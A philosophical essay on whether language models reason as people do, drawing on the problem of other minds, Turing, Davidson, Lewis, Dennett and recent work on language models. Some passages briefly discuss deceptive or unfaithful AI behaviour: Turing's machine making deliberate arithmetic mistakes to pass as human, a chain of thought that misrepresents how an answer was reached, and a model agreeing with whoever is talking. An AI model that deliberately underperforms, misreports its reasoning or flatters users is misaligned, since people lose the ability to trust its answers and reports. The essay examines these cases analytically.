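# Judging whether machines reason as we do: what explanation, persuasion and interpretation can establish

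## The problem of other minds and the three everyday tests

The problem of other minds is the question of how anyone can be justified in believing that another being has a mind when they have direct access only to their own. Philosophers have treated it as a distinct problem since the nineteenth century, but almost nobody worries about it in ordinary life. It has become a practical question because people now take advice from conversational computer programs and argue with them, and have to form some view of whether the programs reason.

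We easily conclude that other people reason, and an ordinary conversation can leave us in no doubt. Suppose a colleague at a clinic claims that text-message reminders have reduced missed appointments. Asked why, she points to the figures for June and July. When someone objects that patients always miss fewer appointments in summer, she replies that the number still fell by a fifth compared with last summer. Then the receptionist mentions that in May the clinic stopped counting late cancellations as missed appointments. The colleague thinks about it, says that this probably accounts for most of the drop, and withdraws her claim.

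Her colleagues have relied on three tests, probably without noticing. They asked her for an explanation, heard the grounds she offered, and could judge whether those grounds would support the claim. They could not observe how she came to believe it, which may have been through a hunch that she backed up afterwards. They also tried to persuade her, and observed whether her stated view changed and what had come just before. It changed after the remark about the counting rule but not after the remark about summer. She would have seemed merely agreeable if she had given way to both, and stubborn if she had given way to neither. Throughout, they interpreted her by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to her that made sense of her words and actions. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes because each is directed at something that can be true or false. Interpretation draws on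 the widest evidence of the three, since anything she does next week may bear on it. If she cancels the order for more reminder software, that fits the belief she has just expressed. If she sends the old figures to the board anyway, her colleagues will want a different reading of her.

Karl Popper thought in 1953 that the act of arguing was nearly enough by itself to dispose of the problem of other minds. In a passage reproduced on the podcast site Goodpods, he observes that anyone who argues with other people has to attribute intentions, and so mental states, to them. He adds that "We do not argue with a thermometer." He thinks that once we understand what causes a machine's behaviour, we may keep questioning it for amusement but we stop arguing with it seriously. This describes well what an arguer assumes, but it does not show that the arguer is right to assume it, and Popper himself allows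 that people sometimes do so mistakenly.

### The problem and its three readings

In the older of two encyclopedia entries on the subject, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, Alec Hyslop traces the problem to an asymmetry. I sometimes know directly that I am in a certain mental state, but I never know directly that someone else is. His examples run from pain and itching to the belief that today is Tuesday, so the asymmetry covers thought as well as feeling. Telepathy would not remove it, because a person who could plug into another's pain would know directly that there was a pain but would have no guarantee that it belonged to somebody else.

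Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, distinguish three readings of the problem of other minds. On the sceptical reading, the question is whether I can establish that anyone else is conscious, when everything could appear to me just as it does now even if no other conscious being existed. On the justificatory reading, we set that doubt aside and assume we are warranted in believing that certain others are conscious, and the question is what procedure gives us that warrant. On the categorical reading, we also set the doubt aside but assume nothing about the being in question, and the question is which procedures, if any, would establish that it is conscious.

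Babic and Wilson state all three questions for consciousness, and each has a counterpart for reasoning. Only the justificatory question is open for the colleague at the clinic, because everybody accepts that she reasons and has only to explain how they know. Accepting from the start that a machine reasons would assume what is in dispute, so the question about a machine must be the categorical one, which is also the reading Babic and Wilson adopt.

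They add that a procedure may fail to show that something is conscious without showing that it isn't, because only introspection gives direct access to consciousness, and a positive finding from introspection would overrule any negative result from outside. This argument is weaker for reasoning, since a person can feel sure that she has weighed the evidence when she hasn't, and her colleagues may be better able to tell than she is.

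### The classical answers

The traditional answer is an argument from analogy. John Stuart Mill gave it its best-known form in 1865, in response to Thomas Reid's charge that the philosophy descending from Descartes ends in solipsism, the view that I am alone in the universe. Mill reasons that I know from my own case that my body is a precondition of my feelings and that my feelings cause certain outward signs. Other people have similar bodies and show similar signs, so I infer that they have feelings too. The newer of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's two entries titled *Other Minds*, by Anita Avramides, records three objections: that nobody could ever check the conclusion, that the argument generalises from a single case, and that it wrongly supposes each of us to learn what a mind is by looking inward. The second objection has caused the most trouble. A. J. Ayer replied that I have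 observed many links between mental states and behaviour. But all of them are mine, and as Hyslop points out, they are compatible with other human bodies behaving as I do without having any mental states. He thinks one case can be enough if it establishes a causal link, preferably from brain states to mental states, since similar behaviour can have different causes. This choice matters for machines, because an analogy based on behaviour gives some reason to think that a machine that talks well has a mind, while one based on brains gives none.

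Many philosophers now prefer an inference to the best explanation. On this view, I believe in other people's mental states for the same sort of reason that a physicist believes in electrons: nobody observes them directly, but they explain what we do observe better than any alternative. Robert Pargetter compared the hypothesis with rivals such as God working other people like puppets, or my being the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, and found the rivals implausible. David Chalmers wrote in 1996 that this was probably as good a solution as we were going to get. The inference does not require the other being to resemble me, so it can apply to animals and to people whose behaviour is very unusual. Andrew Melnyk objected that behaviour alone is not sufficient evidence and that the argument still relies on what I know from my own case. His objection is strongest for things like the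 hurtfulness of pain. It seems weaker for reasoning, where we need to explain why someone held a view under one objection and dropped it under another. The greater difficulty is that an explanation is only ever the best among the candidates. The hypothesis that the colleague saw the force of the receptionist's remark has no serious rival, but there is an obvious rival for a program that people built to produce human-sounding text, so we can draw the inference only after comparing the two.

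A different tradition denies that we infer other minds at all. Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished symptoms, which are evidence for a hypothesis, from criteria, which belong to the meaning of a word. On this view, anyone who has the concept of an itch already connects it with scratching. Critics such as Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor replied that we can be justified in applying a mental word without criteria because the whole scheme of explanation works well, as physicists are with unobservable particles. John McDowell went further in rejecting inference and held that we can literally perceive in someone's face that he is in pain. Fred Dretske's version is more modest. I can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat, and in the same way I can see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger, provided that he would not look angry to me unless he was. Avramides notes that these philosophers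 do not claim that we perceive every kind of mental state. Their usual examples are pain, joy and anger, so their view does not easily extend to the claim that people at the clinic simply heard their colleague reason. Dretske also thought that perception tells me what another person feels or thinks, but that I presuppose that the other is a thinking being. This presupposition is unproblematic for people, but it is the point at issue for a machine.

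### Consciousness, reasoning, and reasoning as people do

These answers developed around sensations and emotions, and applying them to machines tends to blur three claims together. The first is that a system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. The second is that it reasons, meaning that it reaches conclusions based on grounds and would have reached different ones had the grounds been different. The third is that it reasons as we do.

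An infant in pain is conscious without reasoning about anything. Philosophers disagree about whether anything can reason without having experiences, and some hold that thinking in the full sense requires consciousness. Babic and Wilson leave that point conditional when they discuss tests of machine thinking. The difference between reasoning and reasoning as we do is easier to see. Asked for 18 times 25, one person multiplies in columns and another notices that it equals 9 times 50, so both reach 450 by reasoning, but in different ways. "As we do" could mean going through the same steps, making the same mistakes, or answering to the same standards for what counts as a good reason, and a system could match people in one of these respects but not the others.

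The subject here is whether artificial systems reason, and whether they reason as people do. Consciousness is relevant only where an argument about it would, if sound, also have implications for reasoning.

### Turing's reply to the argument from consciousness

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) was already trying to keep these questions apart. He calls the question whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaces it with one based on a party game. An interrogator, alone in a room, exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most commentators take the machine's task in this new version, the imitation game, to be passing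 for a human, with a human as its competitor. Because the messages are typed, the machine is not penalised for how it looks or sounds.

Turing considers an objection he calls the argument from consciousness, which he takes from a 1949 lecture by Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson refused to grant that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replies that, taken to the extreme, this means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure a man thinks is to be that man. Each person could go on believing that he thinks and the others do not, but instead of arguing about it forever, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks."

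Turing doubts that Jefferson wants to be a solipsist, and offers him a kind of examination that teachers already use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. An examiner asks a poet whose sonnet begins by comparing someone to a summer's day whether "a spring day" would do as well. The poet answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the poet says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then says that Mr Pickwick reminds people of Christmas, which is a winter's day, and that he would surely not mind the comparison. The poet replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. The examiner is using the tests from the clinic when he asks for reasons and then tries, unsuccessfully, to dislodge the poet with a bad argument. If a machine could keep this up, Turing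 does not think Jefferson would still describe its answers as an easy contrivance.

The reply works against someone whose doubts about machines would, if consistent, extend to his neighbours. It has less force against someone who accepts Mill's argument and believes in other human minds partly because other humans have bodies like his own. He can decline to extend the convention to a machine without being a solipsist. He may also point to how the machine acquired its ability to converse, as Babic and Wilson do. Turing's parity between people and machines holds only to the extent that conversation is what convinces us that other people have minds.

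Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, read Turing's claim for the game as a limited one. If something can carry on a conversation with us under questioning, we have good grounds for supposing that it has intelligence of the kind we have. Failing doesn't show that a machine lacks intelligence, since even an intelligent machine would give itself away at the first direct question if it refused on principle to lie. The test is also harder than fooling someone who suspects nothing, because the interrogator knows that one of the two is a machine. Turing did not think that the mysteries of consciousness had to be solved first. He may not have been aiming at a precise criterion either. In introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, Jack Copeland reports that Turing's friend Robin Gandy said it was intended less as a contribution to philosophy than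 as propaganda, to get people to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently.

Success in Turing's game is weak evidence that a machine reasons as we do. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds receives the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing may or may not have intended the error, but he says later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, so that its accuracy didn't give it away. Such a machine would add correctly by its own method and then disguise the result. Turing acknowledged as a very strong objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a man does. He answered only that we need not worry about this if a machine can play the game successfully. That answer is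 enough if we are asking whether machines can think, but it doesn't meet the objection if we are asking whether they think as we do.

### What a language model is, and what there is to look at

Turing wanted his definition of a machine to include devices that work but whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used largely experimental methods. Language models are such machines. Each is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that engineers train to predict text. Babic and Wilson illustrate training with a toy model that predicts people's weight in pounds by multiplying their height in centimetres by 1.1 and subtracting 10, so that someone 180 cm tall is predicted to weigh 188 pounds. The 1.1 and the 10 are the model's parameters, and training it means using data to find good values for them. A modern language model has billions of parameters or more, arranged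 in layers, with each layer working on the output of the one before.

Training starts with roughly random parameters. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the word that did come next more probable. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of human writing produces a system that can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further by giving it examples of good answers to imitate, adjusting it towards answers that human raters prefer, and rewarding it for solving mathematics or programming problems whose results a computer can check. To produce an answer, the finished model computes probabilities for the next word, and a program picks a word, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

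A model's weights (the bulk of its parameters) change during training, when Babic and Wilson's statement that they change continuously is true. In ordinary use the weights normally stay fixed, and the text the model receives varies from one exchange to the next. This matters for the test of persuasion, because a model's parameters do not change when a user talks it out of a claim. The argument becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next words, and a new conversation without that text will usually start from the old position.

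Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is working that the model writes out before it gives its answer. Asked for 17 times 24, a model may first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then give 408. Since each word it writes becomes input for the words after it, the working can help the model reach the answer, much as writing on paper helps someone multiply by hand. An explanation that a user requests afterwards is also generated text, but it comes after the answer and so cannot have helped to produce it. Even when the working comes first, the answer may not have come from it. When developers reward a model for correct final answers, they favour whatever working goes along with correct answers, and that need not be an accurate record of how the network got there.

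A network computes each word by arithmetic, and anyone with access to the model can record all of it, but the billions of numbers involved are hard to understand. Interpretability research tries to explain what a model is doing, especially by examining these internal states. Some methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. Babic and Wilson imagine an applicant, Henry, whom an automated admissions system rejects with a grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 1200. Trying other inputs may show that he would have been admitted with a score of 1400, an average of 3.9, or a smaller improvement in both. These can all be true together, and none of them shows how the system reached its decision. Other methods examine the network's internal activity. A researcher can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to read information from that activity, such as whether a sentence the network has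 just processed is true. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, the researcher can alter that activity while the model is running and see whether the answer changes.

Babic and Wilson doubt that anyone will recover the workings of a large model by such means. Even partial success would, in principle, let investigators compare a model's account of its reasons with the computation that produced the answer. The people at the clinic could check their colleague's account of her reasons only against more of what she said and did.

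## The view that a system reasons if its conduct is best explained by reasons

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and reasons is to be a system whose conduct makes most sense when we ascribe beliefs and reasons to it. On this view, the people at the clinic could judge whether their colleague had reasoned from what she said and did, without looking for a further fact inside her head. The best explanation of her change of mind is that she saw the force of the receptionist's remark, and its being the best explanation is what makes it true.

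In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, whether someone has a particular belief is an objective, internal matter, like whether he has a particular virus, and observers can often make good guesses about it. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether he has style or talent. A dancer's talent is not an object inside her body, but critics can still be wrong about it, and her next few performances may show that they are.

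Two considerations favour the second comparison. First, people successfully ascribed beliefs to one another for thousands of years while knowing nothing about neurons, so whatever they were detecting must show in conduct. A realist can accept this, since a virus also shows in its symptoms. The other consideration is harder for a realist to accommodate. If a scan revealed that the colleague's brain worked quite unlike anyone else's, her friends would be astonished but would hardly conclude that she had never had a reason for anything.

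### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

At the clinic everybody shares a language and most of their beliefs, which makes it hard to see how interpretation works. Philosophers have therefore imagined an interpreter who starts with neither. Ali Hossein Khani's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea to W. V. O. Quine, who in 1960 described a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would have said. Once she has worked out his words for yes and no, she can ask "Gavagai?" while pointing to another rabbit, and then to an owl. Her only evidence is whether he agrees or disagrees in circumstances they can both observe.

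Quine thought that this evidence would never settle the translation. Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, so a second linguist could translate "gavagai" that way and no answer would contradict the translation. To rule this out, the first linguist might point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the expression she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. In practice the linguist will choose "rabbit", because she assumes that the man, like her, believes in rabbits. If her translations make him sound silly, she has probably mistranslated him. This is an early version of the principle of charity, a name that Quine took from Neil Wilson.

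Donald Davidson, Quine's student, changed the task in 1973 from translation to what he called radical interpretation. A translator pairs sentences with sentences, which someone could do without understanding either language. Davidson's interpreter wants to know under what conditions the speaker's sentences are true. She first finds out which sentences the speaker holds true and when. She can recognise that the speaker holds "Es regnet" true without knowing what it means, and she notices that the speaker does so when it is raining nearby.

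Which sentences a person holds true depends on both what her words mean and what she believes. If the interpreter knew either, she could work out the other, but she knows neither. So a theory has to interpret a speaker's utterances and specify some of her beliefs at the same time, as Davidson put it in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). The interpreter starts with charity, supposing that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent and that the speaker generally notices what is plainly there, such as rain. She can then propose that "Es regnet" is true in the speaker's language if and only if it is raining.

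She then tests the proposal on other days and with other sentences, because a theory could get every truth value right and still be useless. "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true, and grass is green, so it is correct that the sentence is true if and only if grass is green. The interpreter can reject this reading once she has heard "Schnee" in many sentences, always in connection with snow, and "weiss" applied to other white things. She ends up with rules that assign references to words and derive from them the truth conditions of any sentence the woman might utter. She may decide along the way that some of the woman's beliefs are false. Khani stresses that Davidson's aim was to make the speaker as intelligible as possible, and attributing an understandable mistake to her sometimes achieves that better than attributing a true belief.

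Interpretation requires charity because if the interpreter supposed that the woman was wrong about nearly everything, nothing the woman said would be evidence of what she meant. Even the two sides at the clinic could disagree only because they agreed on what an appointment was and which months came before June. Davidson concluded more broadly that we can make no sense of a way of thinking wholly unlike ours. The need for charity also means that an interpreter cannot find a speaker's beliefs first and look for reasons later. To ascribe beliefs at all, she has to find a pattern in which most of them support one another and make sense of what the speaker does.

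### Lewis and the facts about Karl

David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more information. She knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his physical history, and how these depend on one another. From this she must work out what Karl believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean. No real interpreter could do this, but Lewis says that doesn't matter, because he is asking how some facts determine others. He assumes that whatever the physical facts leave open about Karl's mind is indeterminate.

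The solution has to satisfy six principles, which Lewis takes from our common-sense theory of persons. His principle of charity allows for differences in experience, so we should not simply credit Karl with our own beliefs. We should look for a single way of learning from evidence that would have led us to roughly our beliefs, given our lives, and Karl to roughly his, given his. Karl's desires, like ours, should come from basic values that we and he more or less share.

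The rationalisation principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis would spell this out with decision theory. In its simplest form, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where P(*s*) is how probable Karl thinks each possible state of the world *s* is, and U(*a*, *s*) is how much he values the result of doing *a* in that state. The action he actually takes should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it. Suppose that Karl leaves home with an umbrella. We ascribe to him a value of 8 for carrying it in any weather, 10 for walking without it and staying dry, and 0 for getting soaked. If he thinks the probability of rain is 0.6, going without is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking the umbrella makes sense. If he thinks it is 0.1, going without is worth 9, and our interpretation makes him irrational. We have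 to revise something, but it could be the probability or it could be the value, since Karl may like how he looks with an umbrella.

The other four principles concern language. Karl and the people he talks to should normally try to speak truly and expect the same of each other. A finite set of rules, preferably simple ones, should generate the meanings of his sentences. What he is disposed to say should usually reveal what he believes, and his beliefs should be the same whether expressed in his language or in ours.

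Lewis criticised Davidson for relying too much on language to reveal people's beliefs and paying too little attention to their other behaviour. Lewis would first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, and only then assign meanings to his sentences. This order suits people and animals but is awkward for a program that only converses, because it does little besides produce sentences. The physical facts could partly compensate, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) adapts Lewis's problem to AI by starting from the computational facts about a system. Lewis later conceded, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that he had stated the problem too individualistically, by considering Karl apart from others of his kind. It is far from obvious whether a language model's kind is other models or the people whose writing it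 learned from.

### Thermostats, lecterns and real patterns

One objection to the view that beliefs belong to whatever we can interpret as having them is that everything might then seem to have beliefs. Dennett's answer starts from three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature and what the thing is made of, as when we predict that a pot of water on a stove will boil. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, which is how we know that an alarm clock will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, decide what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. The intentional stance is usually the only practical one for playing against a chess computer, since expecting it to defend its queen works much better than trying to follow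 its circuits.

Dennett argues that the intentional stance reveals something that even complete physical knowledge could miss. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to buy some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only by calculating the path of every particle. They would find the listener's success miraculous. Dennett says, in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", absorbing physical disturbances that might as well be random. For example, the husband will take another road if his usual one is closed.

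A lectern is a much worse candidate. Dennett points out that we gain no power to predict anything by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, because we already knew it would stay where it was. A thermostat is less clear-cut. In Philosophy Now, Dennett recalls how he first presented the idea and allows that one can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, which "wants" to maintain a temperature and updates its "belief" about the current one. But the design stance works just as well, so we lose nothing by dropping talk of wants and beliefs. Dennett accepts that there is no sharp line between a thermostat and a person, but the closer a system is to a person, the more we would lose by dropping such talk.

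In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tried to say what makes such a pattern real and not merely convenient. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Some groups of cells, known as gliders, keep their shape while moving across the grid. An observer can predict the grid by applying the rule to every cell, or can predict that a glider will keep going, which takes hardly any work and is wrong only when something gets in its way. Dennett proposes that data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing them completely, even if the description has some errors. This answers the charge about the lectern well, but leaves open how much briefer the description must be and how many errors it can have.

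### The case of Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use a similar standard. On their account, a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predicts accurately enough across a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails this test, since gravity explains the fall at least as simply and more accurately. But a person's desire for coffee does explain why she buys it, because an explanation in terms of her cells would be vastly more complicated and hardly more accurate.

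The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written but contribute nothing of their own. Lederman and Mahowald take this rival view of language models more seriously than any other. They call it bibliotechnism, and half of their paper defends it. A photocopied sentence means something because somebody wrote the original, even if the copier ran by accident. New sentences can inherit meaning too. A program might take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another copied from its data. The result, "Barack Obama was born in 1564", is false and perhaps new, but it is meaningful because the program copied the words and reliably preserved the sentence's structure. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve intelligibility in a similar way. The models produce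 sensible text because they learned from sensible text, and would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

New names are harder to explain on the view that a language model is like a library. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a pamphlet attacking the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. It is unlikely that anyone in the training data had called him that, so the model probably did not copy the reference. In a second version, the model would draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts, and describe it using those names, so the objects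 themselves would not have existed before the conversation. Lederman and Mahowald expect that models can do this, but they assume it for the sake of argument and do not test it.

A defender of the library view could look for a human whose intentions give "Marion Starlight" its reference. The people who rated the model's answers during training are candidates, but Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without such training could do the task too. The model's creators might have intended its words to mean something. But one team could build a model to measure the probabilities of sentences while another built the same model to converse, and it would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text. Perhaps the person who typed the request intended the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But then the name would refer to nobody if a random process had generated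 the same request, which seems wrong to Lederman and Mahowald. They find an appeal to the reader most promising, but readers can also understand words that the wind blows into sand, and it is then hard to explain why those words don't mean anything.

It is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts what the model will say next. If asked whether Marion Starlight was older than Danton, it should say yes, because Robespierre was born in 1758 and Danton in 1759. If interpretationism is true, success in explaining and predicting the model's answers this way is direct evidence that it has beliefs, desires and intentions.

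Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have these states. They do not claim to have shown that interpretationism is true. The effect may be small. Suppose that someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3. If these cases raise her probability that models have beliefs from 0.4 to 0.7 on the assumption that interpretationism is true, and leave it at 0.1 on the assumption that it is false, her overall probability rises only from 0.19 to 0.28. The exchange also bears more directly on intention than on reasoning, and a single exchange is a narrow basis for a claim about a wide range of circumstances. Lederman and Mahowald think that only careful analysis of many kinds of behaviour will settle the matter.

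Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein examined more of that behaviour in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argue that language models have internal representations of the world on several leading theories of representation. But a system with beliefs and desires should also have stable dispositions to act on them, and they found the evidence for these inconclusive. Interpretationists need the dispositions more than the representations, because if a model seems to want one thing under one wording of a request and the opposite under another, no single set of desires will explain much of what it does.

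Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), where they conclude that systems like ChatGPT understand, know, believe, desire and intend. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of mind or details of how the system computes. From these they infer that it has knowledge and beliefs, since something that answers a question generally knows the answer, and whatever knows something believes it. They respond to examples of blunders and fabrications by pointing out that people also blunder and fabricate but are still thinkers. The argument doesn't rely on interpretationism, but it depends heavily on those first observations. A railway information board answers questions in some sense without knowing anything. If ChatGPT answers them in a richer sense, critics will ask what makes it richer,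 which brings back the question of how best to explain its conduct.

### Shanahan's case for caution

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) compares two short conversations. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might naturally say that both of them knew. Shanahan accepts this as shorthand, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park. But Bob understands that Alice asked him something and that his answer will affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can look at a map, ask somebody who has been there, or debate it with her. BOT's underlying model computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan holds that BOT has no beliefs in the full sense because it cannot check its words against anything outside them.

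Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the larger system around it, and his argument is weaker for some larger systems. He grants that it is more tempting to say that these systems have beliefs when the model consults reference sources, receives images, or directs a robot fetching sponges. Many systems now search the web, run programs, and correct themselves when the results are unexpected, so they have at least part of what BOT lacked. His remaining reason for caution is that people learn to speak by doing things together in a shared world, while a model acquires most of its language from text alone.

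Shanahan says reasoning is "harder to settle" than belief, because logic does not depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean. A system therefore doesn't need access to the world to draw the correct conclusion, but Shanahan questions how it reaches that conclusion. We can trust a theorem prover because the steps of its computation mirror the steps of the proof. A language model may only be imitating the form of valid arguments, and he thinks we could fully trust its arguments only after discovering inside it a mechanism that followed the logic. Nobody has found such a mechanism in Bob, but an interpretationist would reply that finding one is a requirement for trusting a system's arguments, not for saying that it reasons.

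Shanahan has since changed his emphasis more than his view. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which he wrote with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, suggests that we can use ordinary psychological words for a conversational system if we think of it as playing a character. The paper gives the example of a guessing game in which the system claims to have thought of an object. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the system may name a different object each time, always one that fits its earlier replies, so it need not have been thinking of any of them. In a 2024 note, Shanahan added that some readers had wrongly taken his earlier paper to mean that language models are nothing but next-word predictors. He said he had been concerned with how we use words, not with what the systems ultimately are.

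The guessing game suggests a way to check the story about Marion Starlight. If we stopped the model after "born in the 18th century" and let it continue many times, it might describe Robespierre in one continuation and Mozart or Washington in others. Then it would be wrong to say that the model had intended the name for Robespierre from the start. It would be more plausible to attribute that intention to the model later, when the details left only one candidate. It would also be more plausible if the model wrote a chain of thought, since it could write down Robespierre's name there before inventing the other one.

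### When several interpretations fit

Quine's two linguists show that different interpretations can fit the same evidence. Davidson was not worried that such cases undermine the claim that the best interpretation is true. If one took "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, every sentence would keep its truth value. He compared this with measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where the numbers differ but nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. The comparison is convincing for reasoning, because systematically changing what words refer to leaves the connections between sentences intact. Someone who infers that Rome is in Europe from its being in Italy makes an equally good inference on either reading.

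Other cases are less harmless. Suppose that a woman calls emeralds blue. We can interpret her as meaning green by "blue" and being right about emeralds, or as meaning blue and being wrong. Davidson thought that nothing in the world would force us to choose. Lewis accepted that some people's states are confused enough to allow several imperfect interpretations, and gave the desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he refused to believe that two conflicting interpretations of someone's beliefs and desires could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. He wrote that a proof that they could satisfy all the constraints found so far would only show that we had not yet found them all. He called this a credo, and he had no argument that the missing constraints exist. He later proposed one, that an interpretation should favour natural properties, such as being a rabbit, over contrived ones,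 such as being an undetached rabbit part. Dennett, by contrast, accepted that two interpretations could tie for best, with no further fact to decide between them.

Ties between interpretations matter more for language models, because the tied interpretations can disagree about whether the model reasoned at all. When a model drops a claim after a user objects, it may have seen the force of the objection, it may aim to agree with whoever is talking, or it may be playing someone who sees the force of objections. The user can test between the first two by raising a bad objection, since a model that aims to agree would accept that too. But the first and third fit the same conversation, however long it lasts. An interpretationist can reply that the conversation is only part of the evidence. A model will often take on another character when a user asks it to, and defend views that it has just rejected.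 We would expect this if the model plays characters, but not if it simply believes what it says. The best interpretation would then ascribe to the model only the beliefs that persist across its characters and guide how it plays them. If nothing the model did in any circumstances distinguished playing a reasoner from being one, an interpretationist would say that there was no difference between the two. Critics find this hard to accept, and Ned Block sharpened their case by imagining a machine that looks up all its sensible replies in an enormous table.

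### Davidson's doubt about typed conversation

Davidson himself doubted that Turing's game could show that a machine thinks. His objection in *Turing's Test* (1990) was that the interrogator sees too little of what is outside the machine, not that he cannot see inside it. Radical interpretation depends on noticing, for example, that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it rains. An interrogator who receives only typed messages cannot observe what prompts them. He knows what the words would mean if a person had typed them, but to know that the machine means anything, he would need evidence that it connects its words with the things they are about.

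This doubt comes from Davidson's account of how thoughts get their content. When a child says "table", the causes of her utterance include the table, the light it reflects, and the nerves firing in her eyes. Nothing about the child alone makes her word about the table rather than the light or the nerves. But her mother also responds to the table, and each can see the other responding to it. Davidson called this triangulation, with the table as the common cause of both responses. He thought that without it there would be no answer to what a creature is thinking about, and so no thoughts. Shanahan makes a related point when he says that people can "triangulate" on objective reality to settle their disagreements, and that a language model by itself cannot.

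One reply is that most of our own words work without such contact. Nobody alive has met Shakespeare, but we can refer to him because a chain of speakers connects us to people who did. Lederman and Mahowald discuss a proposal by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that a model could refer to Shakespeare in the same way if it belongs to our speech community. Davidson could answer that we would first have to show that the model belongs. People who use Shakespeare's name have learned other words by handling cups and watching rain, and reproducing the name isn't enough for membership, since a photocopier can do that.

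Another reply is to give the system the contact with objects that it lacks. A system with a camera and a microphone can respond to the same cup as the person talking to it, and someone watching both can see what prompts its words. This answers Davidson's complaint about evidence, but if the system learned its language from text alone, he could still question whether its words had acquired their meaning in the right way. Even a system that only exchanges text shares that text with its user. If a model draws a picture in typed characters and names one corner of it, the user can point out a mistake in that corner, and the model can correct it. Both respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. The same is true when they repair a computer program or when one of them finds a gap in a proof. Davidson's doubt is therefore much weaker when a model reasons about text it shares with the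 user than when it talks about rabbits and rain.

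## The view that a reasoner is one who can be held to its reasons

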